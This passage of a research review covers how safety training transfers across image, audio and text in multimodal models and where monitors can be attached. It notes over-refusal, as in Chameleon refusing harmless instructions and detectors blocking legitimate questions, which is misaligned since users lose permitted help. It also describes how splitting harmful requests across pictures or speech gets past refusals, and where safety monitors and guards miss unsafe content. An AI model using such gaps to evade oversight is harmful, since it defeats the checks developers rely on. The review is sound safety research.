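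A model that no longer works properly can also have a low rate of unsafe answers. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran the text unlearning experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B and got safety rates of 95 to 99.8 percent on three benchmarks, but the model repeated itself and scored zero on two tests of general ability. In the original experiment, accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68 percent, so the damage probably depends on the training settings.

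### When the question gives the picture away

Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the success of text training: the text in most benchmarks already reveals the harm in the image. They call this visual safety information leakage (here, "text leakage").

Suppose a school canteen's assistant has learned, from written requests only, to turn down recipes that contain peanuts. A tester shows it a photograph of a jar of peanut butter and asks, "Can I put peanut butter in the cake?" The assistant declines, but it would have declined without the photograph, so this doesn't test whether the lesson carries over to pictures. Asking "Can I put this in the cake?" with the same photograph does test it, because the assistant has to recognise the jar and connect it with the rule.

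Hu and colleagues measured leakage with a version of Llama Guard that accepts images. It judged each image-text pair and then the text alone, and a pair leaked if both verdicts were "unsafe". In four common benchmarks, nearly every pair judged unsafe also leaked, and the two rates differed by less than one percentage point. But a classifier that made little use of the images would produce the same result. This classifier judged only 31 percent of the pairs in one benchmark unsafe, and the pairs it missed may be the ones whose harm is in the image.

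The training results are stronger evidence. After fine-tuning on written refusals alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 96 to 99.6 percent of the prompts on three of these benchmarks. The best method trained on image-text pairs scored 97 to 99.9 percent. If a model can pass a benchmark without any harmful pictures in its safety training, the benchmark may not require interpreting such pictures.

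The researchers then built a benchmark without leakage, also called VLSBench. It has 2,241 image-text pairs. GPT-4o rewrote each question to sound harmless, so the risk appears only when the question is read together with the picture. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and counted a reply as safe if it refused or gave an adequate warning.

| Model | Safe answers before training | After text fine-tuning | After image-text fine-tuning |
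|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 9% | 15% | 28% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14% | 67% | 78% |

Hu and colleagues stress that text training falls behind image-text training once the leak is gone. That is true in all three rows, but they say little about how much text training still achieved in the last row, where it raised Qwen2-VL's safety rate by 54 points, compared with 65 for image-text training. Most of the benefit in this model did not require harmful pictures.

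We would want to know how the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL responds to the same questions without the pictures before accepting that as proof of carry-over. It may have learned to respond cautiously to vague questions in general, and some of the rewritten questions still hint at secrecy or danger. On a subset of 200 pairs, the original Qwen2-VL refused 19.5 percent of the questions without a picture and 1 percent with one. It may have refused some of the questions without pictures simply because it had nothing to look at.

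A failure to carry safety from text to images explains at most part of the other models' low scores. Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures in the subset with captions and tested two text-only language models, which answered safely only 22 and 33.5 percent of the time even though they had all the information in writing. Part of the difficulty is combining two pieces of information that are innocent on their own, which Palaskar and colleagues also found hard for models. A better measure of carry-over would compare each trained model's score on pictures with its score on captions of them.

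LLaVA-1.5-7B may also be able to recognise more harm than it acts on. A written safety instruction raised its safety rate from 6.6 to 44.5 percent on a subset of 500 pairs, more than any training method achieved on the full benchmark. The instruction might also have made the model add warnings to harmless pictures, which the experiment did not control for.

### The same unlearning in three late-fusion models

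Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, come closest to comparing designs under the same safety training. They applied the unlearning loss of Chakraborty and colleagues to three models with LLaMA-family backbones. LLaVA-1.5 uses a projector, InstructBLIP first compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS processes images through cross-attention layers inside the backbone.

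After all three models underwent text unlearning, Llama Guard rated fewer than 0.5 percent of each model's answers to 500 image prompts as unsafe. However, the images contain written requests, so they test whether text unlearning carries over to words the model reads in a picture, which is an easier step than recognising a harmful scene.

Even this carry-over was fragile. On 90 other images of written requests, in more varied styles, the models failed to refuse between 58 and 69 percent of the time. Balaji and colleagues treat these figures as the share of harmful behaviour that returned, but they include garbled, useless answers. Llama Guard rated 16 to 39 percent of the answers unsafe, which is probably too low because it missed 74 percent of the answers from unlearned models that human annotators considered unsafe. The paper gives no figures for these 90 images before unlearning, so it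 is hard to tell how much of the unlearning failed to carry over.

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, unlearning with image prompts and testing with 72 text prompts. Unsafe answers fell from 36 to 14 percent in LLaVA, from 32 to 10 percent in IDEFICS and from 15 to 3 percent in InstructBLIP. The researchers attribute the differences to how each model connects images to text. But the final rates for LLaVA and IDEFICS differ by only three answers out of 72, and the models also have different encoders and image training.

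In another test they changed only the encoder, or only its connection to the backbone, and found no effect on responses to text-only requests. They infer that harmful behaviour resides in the language model. For LLaVA, at least, this result was inevitable, because a text-only request never passes through the encoder or projector.

### Moving images closer to text during training

If safety learned from text does not carry over to images because the backbone represents the two differently, then training that brings the representations together should help, even without harmful images in the training data. Two methods take this approach.

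Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) began *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* by measuring the problem with 20,531 pictures of subjects such as guns, alcohol and bloody scenes, each paired with a caption. They asked three adapted models to describe the toxic content. Averaged over seven subjects (calculated from the paper's tables), Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic answer for 75 percent of the captions and 5 percent of the pictures, and LLaVA-1.6 did so for 33 and 1 percent. Not every description of a picture is a safety failure, since describing a photograph of cigarettes does no harm. The contrast still matters because each picture and its caption were meant to have the same content.

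TGA (text-guided alignment) trains a LLaVA-style model on ordinary image data with an extra loss that pulls the average hidden state of a picture towards that of its caption at every layer. A related text, retrieved from a large database, accompanies the picture as a guide. The trained model avoided a toxic answer for 21 percent of the harmful pictures on average, while its language model, Mistral-7B, did so for 34 percent of the written captions. By that measure, a little over three fifths of the text safety carried over, compared with almost none in LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model.

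Part of this gain could be a new form of text leakage. The database includes 5,000 texts on harmful subjects, so if retrieval also runs during a test, the model may receive a sentence about guns along with a picture of one. Xu and colleagues tested this and found that TGA still did better than LLaVA-1.5 even without retrieved text, and that adding such text to LLaVA-1.5 made little difference. Their comparison with unlearning, which reached 13 percent, is less useful because they describe that baseline as text unlearning, but its label matches the weaker image-text version from Chakraborty and colleagues.

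Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, focus on the modality gap, the distance between the regions that image and text representations occupy. They measure it with the modality integration rate:

MIR = log Σₖ FID(image states at layer *k*, text states at layer *k*)

FID, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and spread of two sets of vectors. If each state were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if image states had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and text states had an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be 3² + 1² = 10. MIR adds up these distances over all layers, after rescaling the vectors and removing outliers. A lower value means the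 two sets overlap more, but it doesn't show whether a picture lies near its own caption.

Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 for the gap after pretraining, the earlier stage, which trains only the projector. The paper counts five models but names four. With five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so these figures are suggestive at most.

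The training experiment is better evidence because it changes the gap and keeps the rest of the training the same. The method, ReGap, adds a penalty during pretraining equal to the average squared distance between every image vector and every text vector of the same image-caption pair. This average is smallest when every image vector is at the centre of the caption's text vectors, so the penalty pulls them all towards that point, whatever each one depicts, although Yang and colleagues describe it as fine-grained matching. The penalty shifts the image region as a whole, which would remove an offset like the one in the fire example, but preserving the content depends on the captioning loss.

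In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ReGap lowered the average rate of unsafe answers over seven tests from 50.4 to 44.8 percent. The language model alone had a rate of 12.4 percent on text-only input, so ReGap recovered about 15 percent of the safety lost. The largest improvement, from 68 to 52 percent, came on harmful written prompts paired with real photographs. The rate barely changed, from 59.0 to 58.8 percent, when the harmful request appeared only as words in the image. In this model, ReGap mostly restored refusals that the text prompt should have triggered, as the steering method CMRM does after training.

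The other two models improved more. ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5 to 30.6 percent, and this time the rate for requests written in the image fell too, from 47 to 35 percent. MiniGPT-4's average fell from 54 to 30 percent, but the researchers had trained it on incomplete data and it could not follow the instructions in two of the benchmarks. The penalty may work partly by making the image vectors shorter and so less disruptive. Before training with ReGap, they were more than 30 times as far from the text vectors as the text vectors were from each other. Training with a penalty on length alone would test this.

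### Training on synthetic image and sound vectors

*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text data but pairs each harmful request with synthetic image or audio vectors. To make them, the method starts from the encoder's output for a blank image or silent recording and adjusts it until the model identifies it as the harmful activity or product in the request. The harmful phrase is then removed from the text, and the model is trained to refuse the edited request when it appears with the synthetic vectors. These vectors would mean nothing to a person, but they give the backbone examples of harmful content in image or audio input. Each synthetic example takes 12 to 24 seconds to make on a single graphics card.

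The experiment is useful here mainly because it includes text-only fine-tuning on the same 3,000 written examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

| Model and test | No safety training | Text only | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, harm in a generated picture | 30% | 6% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, picture with the harmful phrase written in it | 63% | 38% | 3% |
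| Qwen2-Audio, whole request spoken | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, only the harmful phrase spoken | 24% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, whole request in text | 15% | 5% | 3% |

Qwen2-Audio is the clearest case of text safety failing to carry over. Text training cut unsafe answers to written requests by two thirds, but it barely helped when the harmful phrase was spoken and the accompanying text was neutral. Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction taken from text works on speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, but their recordings contained whole requests. When a request is split between speech and text, the model has to combine the parts before anything learned from text can apply.

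Results for LLaVA-1.5 were more mixed, as text training removed most unsafe answers to generated pictures, but more than half remained when the picture also contained the harmful phrase. On video, Qwen2-VL's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 53 to 9 percent with text training and to 0.3 percent with SEA. The 53 percent figure is doubtful because another table in the paper implies an average of about 35 percent for the same model and tests.

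SEA's near-perfect scores may overstate how well it generalises. In training, the model is told that the image shows an activity and asked how to perform it, and the test prompts use very similar wording. A model could learn to refuse that wording whatever the image shows. Harmless requests phrased the same way would expose this shortcut, but the main results include none. LLaVA-1.5 also lost general ability, with its score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, falling from 1,486 to 1,114. Training that instead rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer kept the score at 1,463, but unsafe answers averaged 10 percent rather than 2 percent.

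### Chameleon's safety training

All the models discussed so far have a separate encoder. The evidence on early fusion in the strict sense comes from Chameleon, which Meta safety-tuned before release. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* that the 7-billion-parameter version refused 78 percent of 80 harmful written requests and the larger version refused 99 percent. The models also often refused harmless instructions. A safeguard trained only on text also protected Chameleon against hostile images, although the researchers could not extract a refusal direction from image inputs.

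So training on text can still work when an image is present, even in a model that keeps image and text states in separate regions. This makes it less likely that a large modality gap always prevents text safety from working. But the harmful requests were all written out in full, so the result doesn't show that Chameleon would refuse harmful content that appears only in an image. The safeguard also often made the model write gibberish, which may account for some of the protection.

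The refusal direction might be missing because of the separate regions, or because of Chameleon's overcaution, which could leave too few accepted requests to compare with the refused ones. Rando and colleagues mention the failure only in passing. They also do not say which modalities Meta's safety tuning covered, so Chameleon's original refusals can't be used as evidence of what a model learns from text alone.

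### No matched test of early and late fusion

No known experiment gives matched early-fusion and late-fusion models the same text-only safety training. Balaji and colleagues leave early fusion and native training to future work.

Training Chameleon and LLaVA on the same written refusals would not fill the gap, because the models would start from different safety training. Chameleon would start with Meta's safety tuning, and LLaVA-1.5 with whatever refusals it inherited from Vicuna. The models also differ in how well they understand pictures. Chameleon-7B did much worse than a LLaVA model on the questions that Serra and colleagues used. If Chameleon then answered more requests containing harmful pictures, the reason might be that it failed to recognise what the pictures showed.

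Some of the models needed for a cleaner test already exist, including the matched models of Shukor and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) describes models built from the same language model and encoder, some trained with images from the first step and others only after a period of text-only training. It reports how well they predict text and captions. Because the early-fusion models keep an encoder, they could be used to test the effect of timing but not of shared layers. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compares images generated by early-trained and late-trained models. It suggests that after a long period of text-only training, a model can rely on coarse expectations from language and blend the separate colours in a prompt into a generic picture. A model that relied on language in the same way when reading images might miss a harmful detail, but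 the comparison doesn't include safety.

Researchers comparing matched models would still have to decide when to do the safety training. Doing it last in both would be fair, but would leave out the step that many researchers suspect of weakening refusal in LLaVA, which is adding images to a language model that has already learned to refuse. A full comparison would need an early-fusion model and two late-fusion models, one that learns to refuse before images are added and one that learns afterwards. All three should refuse written requests equally often and recognise the test pictures equally well before researchers compare their responses to harmful pictures. The models in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* have at most 3.5 billion parameters, which may be too few to pass the recognition check on anything but obvious scenes.

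## Where oversight can be attached in each design

After safety training on text alone, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-Audio still answered many harmful requests that arrived partly as pictures or speech. The developer of such a model may want targeted oversight, which means detecting, blocking or correcting unsafe behaviour in one modality without disturbing the others. For example, a targeted change would make the model refuse harmful requests containing pictures more often without making it refuse ordinary written questions more often.

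A developer can attach a monitor or a correction at four points: the request before the model processes it, the channel through which an image or sound reaches the text, the layers on which refusal depends, and the answer. In late fusion, the encoder and projector handle only images or sound, and a developer can change them separately. The ablation experiments suggest that refusal depends mainly on the backbone, which processes every modality in both designs, so the separate modules help much more with overseeing the image or sound channel than with overseeing refusal.

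### Guards that check the request first

A guard is a separate model that classifies a request as safe or unsafe. It doesn't use the main model's internal states, so it works with either design. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard for text and images, as an early-fusion model. It is natively multimodal but not early fusion in the strict sense, because it has a vision encoder, which it shares with Meta's Llama 4 models. It classifies the text and image of a request together, and Meta did not design it to classify images alone.

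In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a guard for text, images, video and audio by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 labelled examples. To test whether safety training carries over between modalities, they left one modality out of training at a time and tested the guard on that modality. The table shows F1 scores, which are high only if a guard catches most harmful inputs and raises few false alarms.

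| Modality tested | Included in safety training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered the score by at most 3.4 points. (The paper's averages of 81.8 and 79.4 exclude audio. With audio they are 77.5 and 75.8.) This is good evidence that one guard can cover several modalities, although Qwen2.5-Omni could already classify some harmful inputs before this training. One of the two audio tests consists of written prompts read aloud. The guard did worse on that test when training left out text, so it may treat speech partly as text. Qwen2.5-Omni also has separate encoders for images and sound, so a single monitor for all modalities doesn't require early fusion.

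A guard that checks each modality on its own will miss harm that arises only from the combination. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) found that vision-language models reliably interpret a picture and its caption separately but fail to connect them. Palaskar and colleagues found much the same. Detectors trained on labels also transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. A guard can also fail completely on an unfamiliar format. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta built for conversations about images, labelled every picture safe when given only the picture.

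Filtering an early-fusion model's discrete image tokens for forbidden codes, as one filters text for forbidden words, is unlikely to work well because the codes mostly record local visual detail. The same codes could represent a knife in a kitchen or in an attack.

*ETA* (2024) gives a different reason why discrete tokens might be safer. It argues that image vectors get past refusal because they are continuous, while the language model learned to refuse from discrete text tokens. Mapping the image vectors to text tokens lowered the rate of unsafe answers. But the mapping probably also discards much of the picture, which could lower that rate by itself. Chameleon's image codes are discrete but not words, so refusal training on text would not have covered them either.

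### The channel from image to text

In a late-fusion model, a developer can place a guard between the encoder and the language model. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) does this in a LLaVA-style model by adding trainable "safety tokens" to the image tokens to indicate to the language model whether the picture is safe. A "safety head" classifies the combined features by type and level of risk. Both parts process image features, so adding them does not by itself change how the model handles text-only requests.

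*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "visual guard module" that seems similar but takes its input from much later in the model. It pools the states of the image tokens after the last layer of the language model and passes the result to a small classifier, which labels the picture safe or assigns it to a category of harm. In LLaVA-style prompts, the picture usually comes before the question, so the states of the image tokens cannot reflect the question and the module classifies the picture alone.

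To cover harmful combinations, Lee and colleagues also trained the model's answers on 10,215 examples with every mix of safe and unsafe images and text. This training changed the encoder, the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model (a technique called LoRA). The added weights could also change answers to text-only requests. Switching them off whenever a request has no image would restore the original text behaviour exactly.

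In Foo and Lee's experiments, removing a harm-related direction at the projector hardly changed refusal. A classifier at the projector might therefore detect a harmful picture without indicating whether the model will refuse. The classifier can still block the request itself, but it is much less useful for finding or repairing failures in the model's own refusals. Repairs at the projector can help somewhat, as ReGap did in LLaVA-1.5.

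Freezing the backbone gives the firmest protection for text. Meta deliberately left the language model's weights unchanged while training the image encoder and new cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2-Vision (*Meta's Llama 3.2*, 2024), so it could offer the result as a direct replacement for the text-only Llama 3.1. Freezing also prevents the kind of damage Roh and colleagues caused by fine-tuning the language models of speech systems on harmless recordings.

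The frozen weights preserve how the model responds to text alone, but this protection does not extend to images, and the model can respond differently when the input includes one. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, Llama 3.2-Vision refused far fewer harmful requests when part of the meaning was in an image. Meta had also added safety data in a later stage of training, but its announcement does not specify which weights that stage changed.

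Early-fusion models have no projector where oversight can be attached, but some may pass image information through a narrower channel, as Chameleon does with its end-of-image token. A monitor could read that one position, and a correction could change it. Text-only requests don't contain this token, so the correction would leave them unaffected, as a correction at a projector would.

Serra and colleagues used no harmful images, so whether this would work for safety is untested. A model may also have an end-of-image token without relying on it. Llama 4's prompt format includes one, but Meta describes it only as a marker that encloses the image data.

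### Monitors inside the backbone

A monitor on the backbone's states can use the picture and the question together, and it adds little computation because the model already produces those states. In *OMNIGUARD* (unrelated to the guard of the same name described above), Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which pictures resemble their own captions much more than other captions. They then trained a small classifier on the states at that layer, which was layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B. For speech, they did the same with transcripts and chose layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni.

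Verma and colleagues' classifiers caught 88 percent of harmful requests with images, averaged over eleven tests, and 93 percent of harmful spoken requests. The image classifier caught 92 percent of the image-text pairs in VLSBench, where the text does not reveal the harm. But the image tests contain only harmful requests, so they do not measure false alarms. All the harmless image examples used in training came from one general test of image understanding, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell that test from safety benchmarks. Verma and colleagues trained a new classifier for each modality, so their results do not show that a monitor trained on text works on images.

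Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, also measured false alarms, using two mixture-of-experts models. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones using the routers' scores for the experts at the last position of the prompt. If the classifier flags a request, the system refuses before the model starts its answer. They compared this with steering, which changes the router's scores to favour experts associated with refusal.

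| Model and method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful only in combination, answered | Harmful picture with harmless text, answered | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, unchanged | 3% | 51% | 85% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, steering | 3% | 45% | 84% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, detector | 6% | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| Kimi-VL, unchanged | 3% | 97% | 93% | 68% |
| Kimi-VL, steering | 1% | 96% | 93% | 67% |
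| Kimi-VL, detector | 12% | 1% | 14% | 5% |

The detector worked far better than steering individual experts. The experts chosen for steering had little overlap with the scores the detector relied on most, so a signal that is easy to read can still be a poor way to change behaviour. However, steering along a refusal direction did work in MARS and in the audit by Yin and colleagues.

The detector's false alarms may be more common than the table suggests. Kimi-VL's accuracy on the MMMU exam fell from 43 to 37 percent with the detector on. Requests that pass the detector go to the unchanged model, so the fall implies that the detector blocked about one in seven questions the model would have answered correctly. For Qwen3-VL, the figure is about one in thirty. The detector also blocked every unsafe request on two other benchmarks, but the researchers report no results for safe requests on those.

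Yang and colleagues trained their detector on requests with images. Applying a text-trained monitor to images is harder, as Zou and colleagues found with their probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, even within text, a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. If images also shift the model's internal states, a monitor trained on text needs a new threshold for them.

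*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for correction. The researchers computed directions from harmful text that Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B refused and from risky image-text requests that they answered. Adding these directions raised the models' refusal scores on risky image-text requests, and at some layers it had less effect on harmless requests. If the harmful text came without images, the directions partly reflect whether an image is present, and part of the gain could come from undoing the image shift, as in CMRM.

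Even an accurate monitor adds little if it mostly flags requests the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful written requests, each worded at three levels of explicitness. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Seven monitors, each set to flag 1 percent of ordinary requests, caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. On the indirect versions, two probes on Gemma's internal states caught about 70 percent of the refused requests and just over 20 percent of the answered ones.

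The study used only text, but its results suggest a problem for images. A harmless-sounding question about a harmful picture is also an indirect request, so a backbone monitor may miss the same pictures that the model fails to refuse. A guard at the encoder might make different mistakes because it does not depend on the backbone, but text guards that never used Gemma's states still missed many of the same requests, and combining monitors helped little. Karne got a larger improvement by fine-tuning one guard on several wordings of each request, which raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24 to 89 percent.

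### CASA and the safety token

*Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding* (Kumar, Peri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a monitor trained on text and used on other modalities. Its method, CASA (Classification Augmented with Safety Attention), trains the model to produce a safety token, "safe" or "unsafe", before it answers, and to refuse after "unsafe". The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni using only text requests, about 6,200 harmful and 10,000 harmless.

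CASA adds an attention module that compares the prompt's internal states with those of a sentence warning that the question, audio or image contains a malicious request. The module produces a weight *v* between 0 and 1. During training, *v* multiplies the model's score for "unsafe" and 1 − *v* multiplies its score for "safe". In use, the system rules out all other tokens at this step and replaces the "unsafe" score with *v* and the "safe" score with 1 − *v*. Kumar and colleagues stress that CASA needs no external classifier or additional prediction head, but by this description the added module makes the decision and works much like one.

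The table shows the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model did not refuse. The safety prompt is an added instruction to judge whether the question is harmful before answering.

| Training | JailbreakV-28k | MM-SafetyBench, with images | Hardest audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 38.1% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 7.5% | 8.8% | 25.0% |
| CASA | 0.7% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
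| Ordinary fine-tuning, with safety prompt | 1.8% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| CASA, with safety prompt | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

CASA's advantage is clearest for audio. On MM-SafetyBench, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning until the researchers added the safety prompt, and the reported average reduction of more than 97 percent also appears to depend on that prompt. Without the prompt, CASA failed to refuse 0.2 percent of the benchmark's text-only requests and 19 percent of those whose image combined a generated picture with written words, so safety learned from text carried over to images well but incompletely.

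The attention module accounts for much of the benefit. The smaller model failed to refuse 81 percent of the hardest audio requests before training, 62 percent after training with the safety token alone, and 2 percent with the module added.

The paper doesn't report how often CASA refuses harmless requests, so its effect on over-refusal is unknown. The model's scores on the image test MME rose after training, and human raters mostly judged its answers at least as good as the original model's, so CASA doesn't refuse ordinary questions wholesale. But neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous or harmless questions about disturbing pictures, where over-refusal is most likely.

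CASA doesn't require a separate encoder, so researchers could train Chameleon or Gemma 4 12B with it in the same way. This would be useful because the safety token would show whether a model that answers a harmful picture had first classified it as harmful.

### Checking the answer

A harmful request may arrive as a picture or a recording, but both designs usually answer in text. One text guard at the output can therefore cover every kind of input, however the model combines them. But it can miss answers that are harmful only in context. In the canteen example, "Yes, it will work well in the cake" sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the jar of peanut butter.

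Llama Guard 4 can check a model's answer together with the image in the conversation. *Hugging Face's Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, reports that it caught 69 percent of unsafe answers in English text conversations, 41 percent in conversations with one image and 61 percent in those with several. It wrongly flagged 9 to 11 percent of safe answers in these tests. The sets of conversations probably differ in difficulty, but missing more than half of the unsafe answers with one image is a serious weakness for a guard trained on both text and images. About three quarters of its safety training data was text only, which may partly explain this.

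Meta found that checking requests prevented more violations than checking answers, but also led to more refusals. Checking answers instead gives the model a chance to respond safely to a risky request. Judging answers may also be harder than judging requests. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), another guard for text, images, video and audio, averaged 86 percent on requests and 73 percent on answers, though on different tests.

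A monitor can also work while the model writes. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) measures how readily the model would add a phrase such as "illegal and unethical" to its unfinished answer. This measure still separated harmful from harmless answers in three models with separate encoders when requests included images.

Both designs offer a simple way to block image output. In a model such as Janus-Pro, a developer can forbid the special token that starts an image. In a system with a separate image generator, the developer can stop the language model's instructions from reaching the generator. Either measure leaves text answers available, but the developer still needs a classifier to decide when to apply it.

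### One repair for every modality, or one for each

A correction to shared components can help with kinds of input that the developer never trained on. Yu and colleagues retrained the safety units that text, images and audio had in common, and the models also gave fewer unsafe answers to requests with video. Sharing components also lets an error spread, as they showed by masking those units.

Shared corrections can also degrade answers in a modality they were not calibrated for. *SGM* (2025) compared two corrections to single units in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one derived from text alone and the other calibrated on images with text. Both reduced harmful answers to the same rate, but the text-derived one cut many answers short, leaving more than half under 50 tokens, compared with about 1 percent for the other. On a general image test, the model kept 79 percent of its score with the text-derived correction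 and 93 percent with the calibrated one.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies one correction to text representations and another to visual ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the visual correction raised unsafe answers from 5 to 46 percent on deliberately altered images. Removing the text correction raised them from 7 to 14 percent on a benchmark where the harm is mainly in the language. A developer could therefore adjust one correction without discarding the other, although both act on the same model and may interact.

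Separate modules usually have to be calibrated for each model family. Lee and colleagues trained their visual guard separately for LLaVA, Gemma and Qwen models. Monitors and corrections in the backbone need calibration too, as the failed transfer between LLaVA and Pixtral showed. Within a family, calibration may carry over from one model to another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes trained on a base model ranked requests about as well in its distilled and instruction-tuned successors, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The study did not test a successor with an added image encoder.

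The two designs may differ less than they appear to in diagrams, because software can limit a correction in shared layers to requests that contain an image. That would leave text-only requests unaffected in Chameleon as well as in LLaVA. Late fusion still has the advantage that a developer can replace or retrain the encoder without changing the language model. Most of the evidence for early fusion is indirect, because researchers ran all the internal monitors and corrections in this section on models with separate encoders.

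| Intervention point | Design | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, with a separate guard | Either | Guard by Zhu and colleagues lost at most 3.4 points on a modality left out of safety training | Often misses harm that arises only from a combination |
| Image features at the projector | Late fusion | *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* adds safety tokens and a classifier there | May detect harm without showing whether the model will refuse |
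| Adapter around a frozen backbone | Late fusion | Llama 3.2-Vision kept its text abilities | Does not extend refusal to images |
| End-of-image token | Early fusion with a gate, such as Chameleon | Controls which animal the model names | Untested for safety, and fine-tuning can reroute the information |
| Backbone states, read by a monitor | Either, tested in late fusion | Detector by Yang and colleagues cut overall error from 34 to 4% and from 68 to 5% | False alarms, and may miss what the model also misses |
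| Backbone states, corrected | Either, tested in late fusion | MARS raised refusal of unsafe images | Needs calibration for each model and can reduce usefulness |
| Safety token before the answer | Either, tested in late fusion | CASA, trained on text, cut unsafe answers to images and audio | Over-refusal not measured |
| Answer, with a separate guard | Either | Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers in English text and 41% with one image | Misses many unsafe answers when an image is involved |
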